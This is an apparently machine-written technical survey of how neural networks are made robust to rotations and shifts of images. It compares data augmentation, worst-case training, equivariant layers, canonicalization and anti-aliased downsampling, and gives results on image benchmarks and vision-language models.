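# Making neural networks robust to input transformations: data augmentation, built-in invariance and changed inputs compared

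## What robustness to transformations means, and the three places to build it in

A neural network is robust to input transformations if it keeps giving the right output when its input changes in a way that should not matter, or should matter only in a predictable way. A classifier that labels a photograph "cat" should give the same label after someone tilts the camera, moves the cat slightly to the left or dims the light. Networks do not have this property by default. A network receives a digital photograph as an array of numbers, and a quarter turn moves almost all of them to new positions. An ordinary layer guarantees no particular relation between its outputs for the original and turned arrays. Designers can build in robustness in three places: the training procedure, the layers of the network, or a step that changes the input before the network receives it.

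### One picture and its rotated copies

Rotations of a photograph by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a *transformation group*, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone without leaving the set. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) gives the formal definition, which has four conditions. Applying two members in a row must have the same effect as applying one member of the set (rotating by 90 degrees and then 270 degrees is a full turn, the same as 0). When combining three members in order, it must not matter whether the first two or the last two are combined first. One member must change nothing, and every member must have an inverse in the set that undoes it. The rotations through every possible angle also form a group, with infinitely many members.

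Small rotations can combine into larger ones, so two turns of 20 degrees make 40. Suppose turning an input by up to 30 degrees never changed a network's output, whatever the input. Six 30-degree turns make a half turn, so a half turn could not change the output either, and neither could any other rotation. Exact invariance to small tilts on every possible input would therefore prevent a classifier from telling a 6 from a 9. Someone who wants a classifier to tolerate small tilts but still distinguish the two digits needs that invariance only near the upright images that people actually produce.

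The *orbit* of an input is the set of all versions of it that the group can produce. The cat image's orbit under the four rotations has four members, and starting from any of them gives the same orbit.

Write *f* for the network, *x* for an input and *g* for a transformation in the group. *Invariance* means that the output stays the same when the input changes:

f(gx) = f(x) for every g and every x.

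*Equivariance* means that the output changes in step with the input:

f(gx) = g f(x) for every g and every x.

Rotating a photograph of a cat should leave the label "cat" unchanged (invariance) but rotate an outline drawn around the cat (equivariance). Lippmann and Hamprecht make the same distinction with a molecule, where rotation leaves the energy unchanged but rotates the forces on the atoms. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which *g* leaves the output unchanged.

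Standard layers easily break equivariance. Many networks pass their numbers through a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. ReLU leaves the point (1, 1) unchanged, and a half turn then takes it to (−1, −1). If the half turn comes first, ReLU receives (−1, −1) and returns (0, 0). The order changes the result, so this layer is not equivariant to rotations of the plane.

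### Where each remedy enters

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the total loss over the training examples,

Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ ),

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its correct answer, and L a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping*, start from this expression, and it is a convenient place to see what the remedies change.

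*Data augmentation*, which means training on randomly transformed copies of the examples, replaces each term with its mean over the transformations:

Σᵢ mean over g of L( f(gxᵢ; θ), yᵢ ).

When the group is large, the training program estimates this mean instead of computing it in full. At each step, it applies one random transformation to each example and updates the weights using the results. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) shows that the gradient computed this way equals, on average, the gradient of the full averaged loss. When the output should be equivariant, the program also transforms the target, for instance by cropping a photograph and its depth map in the same way.

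*Worst-case training* puts a maximum where augmentation has a mean:

Σᵢ max over g of L( f(gxᵢ; θ), yᵢ ).

Training on the transformation of each example that gives the highest loss is usually called adversarial training. Finding that transformation would mean trying a fine grid of transformations on every example at every step. To save computation, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) instead draws ten random transformations, runs the network on all ten copies, and trains on the copy with the highest loss.

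An *equivariant architecture* leaves the loss unchanged and restricts the choice of *f*. Its layers satisfy the equivariance equation for every setting of the weights, so training can only choose among functions that already have the symmetry. A network without this constraint, called an *unconstrained model*, must learn the symmetry from data.

*Canonicalization* leaves the loss and the network alone and puts a function *h* in front of them:

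Σᵢ L( f(h(xᵢ); θ), yᵢ ).

The function h moves every input to one standard version of itself, such as an upright pose. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, require that h(gx) = h(x) for every transformation g, so that every member of an orbit has the same output, and that h(x) itself belong to the orbit. For example, subtracting the mean from a list of numbers cancels any constant added to all of them, and sorting the list cancels any reshuffling.

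Canonicalization is one way to produce what Zhong, Bhattad and colleagues (2023) call invariant inputs in *Improving Equivariance in State-of-the-Art Supervised Depth and Normal Predictors*. Another is to replace the original format altogether. For example, a table of the distances between every pair of atoms in a molecule doesn't record the molecule's position or orientation. The new format must still keep everything the task needs, and this table sometimes doesn't, because it is the same for a molecule and its mirror image. Zhong and colleagues also note that some transformations can be handled only through training. They knew of no invariant input or equivariant layer for random cropping and resizing, which discards part of the picture.

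### What each can promise

Training does not guarantee robustness on inputs outside the training set. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, attribute this to the objective, because augmentation minimises an averaged loss and a function can have a low averaged loss without being symmetric. A large network can fit each rotated copy of each training picture more or less separately, so a good fit is little evidence of how it will handle rotated copies of a new picture. Worst-case training has the same gap, because it also takes its maximum only over the training examples and the transformations the program tried.

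There are exceptions, but they depend on strong assumptions. Lyle and colleagues prove that augmentation produces an invariant function when the model is linear and the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima). *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) contains a stronger theorem about ensembles, which are collections of separately initialised networks whose outputs are averaged. If the networks are very wide and are trained with augmentation over the group, the averaged output is equivariant throughout training and on every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data. The individual networks generally are not equivariant, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a network deployed on its own.

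The architectural guarantee is exact and has a short proof. If two layers e₁ and e₂ are each equivariant, then so is the pair:

e₂(e₁(gx)) = e₂(g e₁(x)) = g e₂(e₁(x)).

Equivariant layers preserve the transformation, however many are stacked, and a final invariant layer removes it. This guarantee doesn't depend on the training data or the values of the weights, so it holds even for inputs far from anything in training, which Lippmann and Hamprecht count among the main attractions of the approach. It covers only the group of transformations that the designer encoded, so layers built for quarter turns don't guarantee invariance to a turn of 45 degrees. The designer also has to work out the constraint for each kind of transformation and train the network from scratch, an objection that Lindner and colleagues emphasize. Invariance also doesn't make the output correct, since a network that outputs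 "cat" for every input is perfectly invariant.

*Test-time averaging*, running the network on several transformed copies of an input and averaging the outputs, can reach the same guarantee without special layers. Averaging over the whole group gives

f̄(x) = mean over g of f(gx).

If the input cat is turned by 90 degrees, the four copies to average over are the same as before but in a different order, so the mean cannot change. For an equivariant task, one turns each output back before averaging, and Zhong and colleagues give the corresponding proof. Lyle and colleagues class this full average with architecture because it restricts the resulting function. The computation grows in proportion to the size of the group, and an infinite group has to be sampled, which removes the guarantee. *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026) likewise says that averaging over the group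 guarantees equivariance, while the common practice of averaging over a hand-picked selection of copies does not.

Once the input has been converted to its standard version, canonicalization needs only one run of the network. If *h* maps an input to its standard version and h(gx) = h(x) for a transformation *g*, then f(h(gx)) = f(h(x)) for any network *f*. An equivariant output takes one more step. *Training or Architecture?* (Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) describes running the network on the standardised input, then reversing the standardising transformation on the output.

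This approach works only if *h* returns the same version every time, which is difficult to ensure. Many methods define the standard version as the one that minimises some score, but Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a score may have several equally good minima in one orbit. The search may then return a different one for each copy. Photographs are harder still, because rotating a grid of pixels by, say, 37 degrees requires the program to interpolate new pixel values, so the rotated copies are not quite members of one orbit. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, which is exact for an idealised continuous image, loses its guarantee on a real one for this reason.

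A rule that always makes the same choice can still be a bad one if it sends similar inputs to very different outputs. Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026), in *When and How to Canonize*, illustrate this with a group that either flips the sign of a number or leaves it alone, so each orbit is a pair such as {3, −3}. Taking the absolute value picks the positive member and is a good rule. Another valid rule picks the positive member when its size exceeds one half and the negative member otherwise. It sends 0.51 to 0.51 but 0.49 to −0.49, so the network has to learn about two nearly identical inputs separately. Sverdlov and colleagues also derive upper bounds on the gap between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data. The bound for canonicalization is at best equal to the one for an invariant architecture, and with a badly discontinuous rule it can be no better than the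 one for a network with no treatment of symmetry. They add that the bounds may not be tight. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) proves that no rule can avoid such jumps for rotations and reflections of a set of points when there are more points than dimensions.

### Measuring robustness

Gandikota and colleagues report three accuracies. *Clean accuracy* is the share of untransformed inputs that the network classifies correctly. *Average accuracy* is the share of all transformed copies that it classifies correctly. *Worst-case accuracy* is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly under every tested transformation.

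The last two can lie far apart. Suppose a network labels three pictures at four rotations as follows.

| Picture | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat | cat | dog | cat |
| Frog | frog | frog | frog | bird |
| Ship | ship | ship | ship | ship |

Clean accuracy is 3 out of 3, or 100%. Average accuracy is 10 out of 12, or 83%. Worst-case accuracy is 1 out of 3, or 33%, because only the ship is classified correctly at all four rotations. If both mistakes were on the cat instead, the average would still be 83% because the number of mistakes would be the same, but worst-case accuracy would rise to 67% because only one picture would have any mistakes.

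The worst-case score also depends on how many transformations the test includes, since adding more can lower it but never raise it. Gandikota and colleagues rotate each image in steps of one degree, which gives the network 360 chances to fail. A network that was right 99% of the time at each angle, with independent mistakes, would get all 360 right for under 3% of images. A real network should do better, because its mistakes at neighbouring angles are unlikely to be independent, but worst-case scores from coarse and fine grids of angles are still not comparable.

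*Consistency* is the share of inputs whose prediction does not change under a random transformation. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, measures it by shifting each image in two random ways and checking whether the network gives both copies the same class. Applying the same procedure to the table above, with random rotations instead of shifts, gives 75%. Consistency should be reported with accuracy because it ignores whether predictions are correct, so a network that called the cat a dog at all four angles would score 100% on that picture.

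### Two questions that are easy to confuse

All of this assumes that the network should tolerate the transformation. That depends on whether the correct answer stays the same and whether transformed inputs occur in use. The usual theory of augmentation combines these separate conditions into one assumption. Chen and colleagues assume that a transformed example with its label is about as probable as the original, which requires both conditions to hold.

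*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses handwritten digits rotated by 180 degrees to distinguish whether a transformation preserves the label from whether the transformed input occurs in practice. A 0 rotated this way is still a 0, and such images occur, so a model's symmetry is *correct*. A 6 becomes a 9, which also occurs but has a different label, so the symmetry is *incorrect*. People don't write upside-down 4s, so for a 4 the symmetry is *extrinsic*, meaning that it links real inputs to inputs that never occur.

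If a transformation can change the correct label, an invariant classifier will make some errors however long it trains. It must give the same label to an input and all its transformed versions, so it makes the fewest errors by choosing the most common label among them. If two versions with different labels make up 40% and 30% of the data, the classifier gets at least 30% of all inputs wrong. Worst-case accuracy also becomes misleading, because a tester who keeps the label "6" for the rotated image will mark the correct answer, "9", as an error.

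Some transformations preserve the label but produce inputs that are unlikely in practice. An upside-down cat is still a cat, but testing a classifier for holiday snapshots on rotations over the full circle mostly measures its behaviour on pictures that nobody will submit. Enforcing rotation invariance can also reduce accuracy when the data favour one orientation. Microscope slides and aerial photographs do arrive at any angle, so for them the same test measures performance on realistic inputs.

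## Small rotations and shifts of photographs: random augmentation against worst-case training

People often tilt the camera a little or leave the subject off centre when taking photographs. The resulting small rotations and shifts do not change the correct label, so it is reasonable to want a classifier to tolerate them. They also take little computation to generate, which makes them a good test of what training alone can achieve. Engstrom and colleagues ran such a test in 2017 (published in 2019), and later studies reused its design.

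### The experiment

Engstrom and colleagues tested three collections of labelled images: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 pixels wide), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes, 32 pixels wide) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They rotated each image by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted it by up to roughly 10% of its size in each direction (3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 on ImageNet), filling the gaps with black. They measured average accuracy on random rotations and shifts within these limits. For worst-case accuracy, they searched a grid of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, which gives 775 versions of each image.

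| Images | Training | Clean | Average | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| MNIST | Random augmentation | 99.53% | 99.35% | 95.79% |
| MNIST | Worst-of-10 | 99.48% | 99.37% | 97.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random augmentation | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
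| ImageNet | Random augmentation | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-10 | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

Random augmentation made digit classifiers almost fully robust to small rotations and shifts, and it provided most of the gain in robustness on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it raised worst-case accuracy only from 31.42% to 32.90%, while clean accuracy fell by ten points. Worst-of-10 training, which trains on the hardest of ten randomly transformed copies of each image, raised worst-case accuracy to 52.76% and did not change clean accuracy.

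Exposure to transformed copies alone cannot explain the ten-point loss, because worst-of-10 training also used transformed copies and lost nothing. The augmented ImageNet network was even less robust than the standard one when the grid contained only shifts, with a worst-case accuracy of 45.72% against 60.42%. On CIFAR-10, augmentation lowered clean accuracy by less than three points, so the ImageNet figure is a poor guide to how much augmentation lowers accuracy in general.

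"Standard" training on the two photograph collections already included random crops, a form of augmentation. Without the crops, worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was 16.52%. Engstrom and colleagues also checked whether the networks failed because rotation had cut off the corners of the picture. Lost content was not the cause, because when they added a black border wide enough to keep every original pixel and retrained, the standard ImageNet network's worst-case accuracy was even lower, at 15.38%.

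### Finding the hardest copy

For each image, ordinary training needs one forward run of the network and one backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights. Worst-of-10 training needs ten forward runs to find the hardest copy, but only one backward pass, because it updates the weights using that copy alone. If a forward run and a backward pass take about the same time, worst-of-10 training takes about 5.5 times as long as ordinary training, close to the roughly sixfold increase that Engstrom and colleagues report. Searching the whole grid at every step would multiply the time by hundreds.

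Ten draws help because they are more likely than one to include a failure. If a network fails on 20% of the transformed copies of an image, a single random draw is a failure one time in five, so augmentation spends most of its updates on copies the network already classifies correctly. Ten draws include at least one failure 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the network fails on only 2% of the copies, ten draws include a failure just 18% of the time. Worst-of-10 training therefore misses most rare failures, while the grid test is much more likely to find them.

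Gradient search worked badly for finding the worst rotation and shift of an image, although it works well for attacks that alter individual pixels slightly. The search calculates how the loss changes with the angle and the two shifts, then adjusts them step by step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. After 200 gradient steps per image, the standard ImageNet network still had an accuracy of 63.12%. Ten random guesses lowered it to 47.83%, and the grid lowered it to 31.42%.

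Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift to find out why. The loss had many separate peaks, most of them low, and a gradient search stops at whichever peak is nearest. On MNIST there were also wide flat regions, where the gradient gives no useful direction. The angles that fool a network do not form one continuous range, so it may fail at 8 and 15 degrees but be right at 12. A network may therefore still be fragile even if a gradient search finds no errors. An exhaustive grid search is feasible here because the transformation has only three parameters, the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts.

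Voting adds some robustness after training. It runs the network on several copies of the input, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and outputs the most common label. This is a variant of test-time averaging that counts labels instead of averaging scores. With worst-of-10 training, voting raised worst-case accuracy from 52.76% to 56.45% on ImageNet and from 69.17% to 77.33% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point on ImageNet and rose by two on CIFAR-10.

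Voting works only if the network classifies most of the transformed copies correctly. The standard CIFAR-10 network does not, and voting cut its clean accuracy from 92.62% to 80.37%. On MNIST, voting lowered the standard network's worst-case accuracy from 26.02% to 18.80%.

### Penalising disagreement between copies

Augmentation and worst-case training both reward correct labels, but neither compares the network's outputs on two copies of the same image. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added that comparison to the loss. In its simplest form, the loss for one image becomes

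L( f(x), y ) + λ · D( f(gx), f(x) ),

where D measures how far the prediction for the transformed copy gx lies from the prediction for the original, and λ sets how much the difference counts. One choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of class probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The copy can be a single random one or the worst of ten, and the first term can also use the transformed copy.

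Yang and colleagues trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and tested it on the same grid of 775 copies. Testing on a grid ten times finer lowered the scores only slightly. The rows with a penalty use the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 worst-case | SVHN clean | SVHN worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.11% | 9.52% | 95.48% | 18.85% |
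| Random augmentation | 89.93% | 58.29% | 93.97% | 82.60% |
| Penalty, one random copy | 89.33% | 73.50% | 96.16% | 90.69% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.76% | 71.17% | 96.03% | 90.35% |
| Worst-of-10 with penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% | 96.13% | 92.71% |

Adding the penalty to worst-of-10 training removed about a fifth of the remaining worst-case errors on CIFAR-10 and about a quarter on SVHN. The result for one random copy per image matters more in practice. With the penalty, this training did slightly better in the worst case than worst-of-10 training without it and, according to Yang and colleagues, needed a fraction of the computation. Training on one random copy with the penalty also beat a network with quarter turns and reflections built into its layers, which scored 71.64% on CIFAR-10 when trained with random rotations. That network's guarantee does not cover 30-degree tilts, so the comparison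 favours training.

These scores may be slightly too high, because the experimenters chose λ using worst-case accuracy on the test images. However, they report that the penalty helped over a wide range of λ, so this choice is unlikely to account for the whole gain.

Gradient search was also more useful in training than in testing. Training with five gradient steps per image and a penalty gave 78.93% on CIFAR-10, the highest score in the main comparison. Although gradient search often misses the worst copy of an image, it can evidently still find copies worth training on.

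The penalty also improved clean accuracy on SVHN, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered clean accuracy by almost two points. A theorem by Yang and colleagues gives conditions under which there should be no such trade-off. If all the versions of an image that occur in the data have the same correct label, and the network can represent every invariant function, then with unlimited data the function with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest ordinary loss. If every version also occurs in the data, any function with the lowest ordinary loss must be invariant, so training a network to be more invariant moves it towards the best classifier. SVHN fits this last condition well because its house numbers appear at many tilts. The drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not contradict the theorem, which does not cover finite data or training that stops short of the true minimum.

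In *Feature-level augmentation to improve robustness of deep neural networks to affine transformations*, Sandru, Georgescu and Ionescu (2022) augmented the input and also shifted, rotated and rescaled the grids of numbers that pass between a network's inner layers. They measured how often the predicted label changes when an image is rotated by one more degree. For an 18-layer network on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories, transforming the inner layers lowered this rate slightly, from 6.16% to 5.45%, with accuracy essentially unchanged. The network with the 6.16% rate had already trained on rotations over the same range, up to 15 degrees either way, so ordinary augmentation had not eliminated these label changes.

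### Classes that never appeared rotated

A network trained on rotated images might learn to ignore rotation in general, or it might learn separately what each class looks like when rotated. Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?* During training, they transformed images from some classes half the time and left images from the other classes unchanged. They then tested the network on transformed images from both groups, with every class available as an answer.

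The main experiment used FaceScrub, a set of over 50,000 photographs of 388 people, and twelve transformations, including rotations by 90 and 180 degrees. When only a few people appeared transformed in training, the network recognised transformed images of those people almost perfectly, but it did so by using the transformation itself to identify them. For example, if only one person's photographs appear upside down, being upside down is enough to identify that person. The errors fit this explanation, because the network mostly mistook transformed images of other people for one of the few it had seen transformed.

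As more classes were transformed, accuracy on the other classes improved, but the size of the improvement varied widely between transformations. For colour changes, transforming a few classes was enough. The benefit of blurring and similar filters also carried over well to the other classes. Rotation carried over worst, improving accuracy by only a few percentage points even with the largest number of transformed classes. Zaidi and colleagues suggest that rotation is harder because it rearranges the parts of an object over long distances, while blurring changes each neighbourhood of pixels in place.

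They also looked inside the network. If a unit has activity *a* on the original image and *b* on the transformed one, its invariance score is

1 − |a − b| / (a + b).

The score is 1 if the unit's activity does not change and 0 if the unit responds to only one of the two images. Activities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.2. Zaidi and colleagues averaged the score over the images that activate each unit, so that permanently silent units would not count as invariant. High scores were associated with accuracy on classes that had never appeared transformed in training, but were not necessary for accuracy on classes that had. A network can therefore classify rotated images accurately when it has seen those classes rotated in training, without any general invariance to rotation.

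The rotation result is limited to faces, one fairly small network, and quarter and half turns. Zaidi and colleagues left rotation out of their ImageNet experiment because objects in ImageNet already appear at different orientations. Small tilts of varied objects may carry over better.

A less artificial version of the problem arises when some classes have far fewer examples than others. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) found that networks were much less invariant on the small classes, even to transformations that affect all classes alike. They also found that rebalancing the training data did not solve this, but that it helped to use a second model, which learned the transformations from the data and could then apply them to images from the small classes.

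A few lines of code can rotate or shift any flat picture, so the practical solution is to transform the training images of every class. Poor transfer between classes matters more for changes that code cannot easily make, such as showing an object from a new side. In those cases, the training images for each class must already contain the variation.

### What larger models changed

The ImageNet networks above learned from at most 1.4 million photographs. Later models trained on hundreds or thousands of times as many, and the clearest benefit has been in naming objects. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) reported that networks trained on 300 million to 3.6 billion images were "quite robust" to unusual poses. But in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues found that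 SWAG, the network trained on 3.6 billion images, was still brittle, as were Claude 3.5 and GPT-4. Gemini 1.5 was highly robust. People did better than the networks overall, but only about as well when they saw each image briefly.

By 2026, vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, had little trouble naming the object in a rotated photograph. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed six such models a picture together with a copy rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asked them to pick the object's name from seven options. All six, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 100% on photographs and at least 94.5% on sketches. The test was easy, however, because the models could also see the upright picture.

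Answers to more detailed questions are less stable. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked models questions about photographs, then rotated each photograph by 30 degrees in each direction and asked again. At least one of the two rotations changed the answer for 15% of the images with GPT-4o and 16% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. For five smaller open models, the share ranged from 14% to 30%. Some of these changes are legitimate, because the correct answer to some questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, depends on the picture's orientation. Rosenfeld and colleagues separated out such questions in a further test with larger rotations. Answers to the rest changed less often, but still for a considerable number of images.

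It is not clear that rotation is the main problem. GPT-4o changed its answer after 8% of individual rotations, 8% of shifts of up to 16 pixels, and 8% of trials that only shrank the image to nine tenths of its size. A model that reacts as often to a harmless resizing as to a 30-degree tilt has a general problem with questions it finds difficult. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, supports this. It answered 79% of all questions correctly, but 88% of those on which no change to the image altered its answer. Other models do have a specific weakness. Phi-3.5-Vision, for example, changed its answer after 16% of rotations but only 5% of shifts.

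The share of answers that change also overstates the loss of accuracy, because some changes correct a wrong answer. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, on 6,986 rotated images. Rotation changed 12.2% of its answers, but accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 59.8%, because 390 answers went from right to wrong and 262 went from wrong to right.

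Wani and colleagues compared model sizes within three families and found that larger models answered more questions correctly but changed their answers about as often, or more often, when the image was altered. Between the versions of Gemma-3 with 4 billion and 12 billion weights, accuracy rose from 47% to 53%, while the share of images on which at least one alteration changed the answer rose from 47% to 67%. The second measure combines rotations and shifts with misleading text printed on the image, which was the most disruptive alteration, so it does not isolate the effect of size on robustness to rotation.

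None of these studies searched a full grid of angles and shifts, so their figures are not comparable with the worst-case accuracies from 2017.

The gap is larger on tasks that require an output for each part of the picture. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels, on marking which pixels belong to which object. The test rotated the image by 90 degrees, ran the model, rotated its internal features back, and applied a simple classifier to them. The average overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 0.762 to 0.456, whereas shifting the image with wrap-around left it at 0.760. Blurring cannot explain the drop, because a quarter turn moves pixels to new grid positions without interpolation, so the model's features must not be rotating with the image.

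Vision-language models are also poor at judging how far something has turned. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a photograph was rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. GPT-5 identified all the upright images and 81% of the upside-down ones, but only 41% of those at 90 degrees and 59% of those at 270. People scored at least 97% at every angle. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models detected an object's rotation 84.2% of the time on average, but chose the correct one of three rough ranges of angle only 39.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

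A model can fail these tests and still recognise rotated objects. A perfectly invariant model would fail them completely, because its output could not depend on the angle. The failures do matter for a robot arm or a moving camera, where the model must track an object's orientation as well as identify it.

Niu and colleagues tried extra training on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and it did not fix the problem. After further training on 1,000 photographs, accuracy on upside-down images rose to about 80%, but gains at 90 degrees alternated with losses at 270. Changing the input worked better. They turned each test image by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asked about all four copies, subtracted the added turn from each answer and took a majority vote. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy at 270 degrees from 21% to 86%, but it took four times the computation and worked only because the possible angles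 were known in advance.

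## Moving an image by one pixel: large training sets, anti-aliased networks and crop selection

Moving an image by one pixel can change a classifier's answer, even though a person would not notice the shift. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often this happens in convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and use the same weights at every position. They moved 1,000 random ImageNet photographs by one pixel each, without searching for a harmful direction. When they cropped the photographs as in training and moved the crop by one pixel, the top answer of ResNet50, a widely used network, changed for 6% of images in one public copy of the network and 14% in another. When they shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background, the figures were 20% and 29%.

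The result was surprising because convolution should make a network tolerate shifts, but ResNet50 also has layers that discard values. A convolutional filter responds equally to an eye and to the same eye one pixel further on, so its responses move with the image. ResNet50 later averages each filter's responses over all positions (*global average pooling*). If the layers in between didn't discard values, this average should not depend on where the eye is.

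### How downsampling breaks the argument

Most convolutional networks repeatedly downsample, typically by keeping every second value in each direction. This saves computation and lets later filters cover more of the picture. Suppose a layer receives the row 1, 0, 1, 0 and keeps the first and third values, giving 1, 1. If the row moves one step to the right, with the last value wrapping round to the front, it becomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and the result is 0, 0. The same stripes become solid white or solid black depending on their position. This distortion, called *aliasing*, occurs when a signal is sampled too coarsely for its fine detail. The later layers then receive entirely different inputs, and averaging at the end of the network cannot make the results match again.

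Blurring the rows before downsampling removes the disagreement. If each value becomes the mean of itself and its right-hand neighbour, both rows turn into ½, ½, ½, ½, and keeping every second value gives ½, ½ both times. This loses the stripes, but they were too fine for the coarser grid to represent. In general, the sampling theorem requires at least two samples per cycle of the fastest oscillation in a signal. Azulay and Weiss prove that if a layer's responses meet this requirement, their global average is the same for every shift, even after downsampling.

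If they do not satisfy it, the architecture guarantees invariance only for shifts that are multiples of the total downsampling factor. That factor is about 60 in InceptionResNetV2, so the guarantee covers only about one in 3,600 shifts. A network that never downsamples does not have this restriction. Azulay and Weiss trained one on the small CIFAR-10 images, and it was perfectly shift-invariant and about as accurate as a similar network with downsampling. For large photographs, such a network would require too much computation.

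Global average pooling still helps when aliasing remains. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), replacing a network's final dense layers with global average pooling lowered the average relative loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05. The paper attributes the remaining sensitivity to aliasing in the pooling layers.

### Why random crops in training do not solve it

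The ImageNet networks had already trained on random crops, so a picture and its one-pixel shift were equally likely to appear in training. Azulay and Weiss argue that this teaches invariance only for pictures that resemble the training set. Photographers tend to frame the same subject in similar ways. Almost all ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the dog's face, so a network can fit them all without learning to classify a small terrier in the corner of a picture.

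To test this, they compared each test image with its ten most similar training images. One-pixel shifts almost never changed the answer for the most typical images, but they changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. This correlation does not prove that being unlike the training images causes the changes, because unusual images are also harder to classify, and a network changes its answer more easily when it is uncertain. But a network's confidence seemed to predict the changes less well than similarity to the training images did.

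### Blurring before downsampling

Zhang added blurring to standard networks without removing the operations that made them accurate. One of these is max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. With windows of two values, max-pooling turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one step, the output becomes 1, 1, 1, 1.

Max-pooling is equivalent to sliding the window one position at a time and then discarding every second value. Only the discarding causes aliasing, so Zhang put the blur between the two steps. With blur weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the two outputs become ½, 1, ½, 1 and ¾, ¾, ¾, ¾, which are closer together and have the same mean.

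On ImageNet, the strongest of three blurs raised ResNet50's consistency under random shifts from 89.2% to 91.3%. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, although blurring discards detail. Doubling the number of layers without blurring raised consistency to only 89.8%. Blurring added little computation. The largest blur increased the running time of a CIFAR-10 network by 12%.

On CIFAR-10, blurring made a VGG network more consistent than data augmentation did. Its consistency was 88.1% when trained without shifted copies and 96.6% when trained with them. The largest blur without shifted copies gave 98.1%, and combining the two gave 98.8%. Consistency fell when Zhang made the blur weights trainable, presumably because the loss rewards correct labels rather than stable ones.

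Blurring only partly fixes the problem. When Azulay and Weiss tested ImageNet networks with blurring on shrunken photographs, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the predictions. The cause is the nonlinear functions between the layers. If the next layer subtracts 0.8 from each value in the example above and ReLU then sets the negative results to zero, the first row becomes 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and the second becomes 0, 0, 0, 0. The two rows had equal means before this step, but now their means differ.

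### Letting the image choose the grid

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, left the detail in place and changed which values downsampling keeps. The values at odd positions in a row and those at even positions form two subsequences, called the row's *polyphase components*. Ordinary downsampling always keeps the same positions, so it switches to the other subsequence when a one-step shift swaps the two. *Adaptive polyphase sampling* calculates the norm of each subsequence (the square root of the sum of its squared values) and keeps the one with the larger norm.

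For 1, 0, 1, 0 the candidates are 1, 1 and 0, 0. They are the same after the shift, so the layer keeps 1, 1 both times. An image has four candidates, one for each combination of odd or even rows and columns. Each downsampling layer in effect performs a small canonicalization. It keeps the same values for the original and the shifted image, though their positions may change, so ReLU cannot create a difference.

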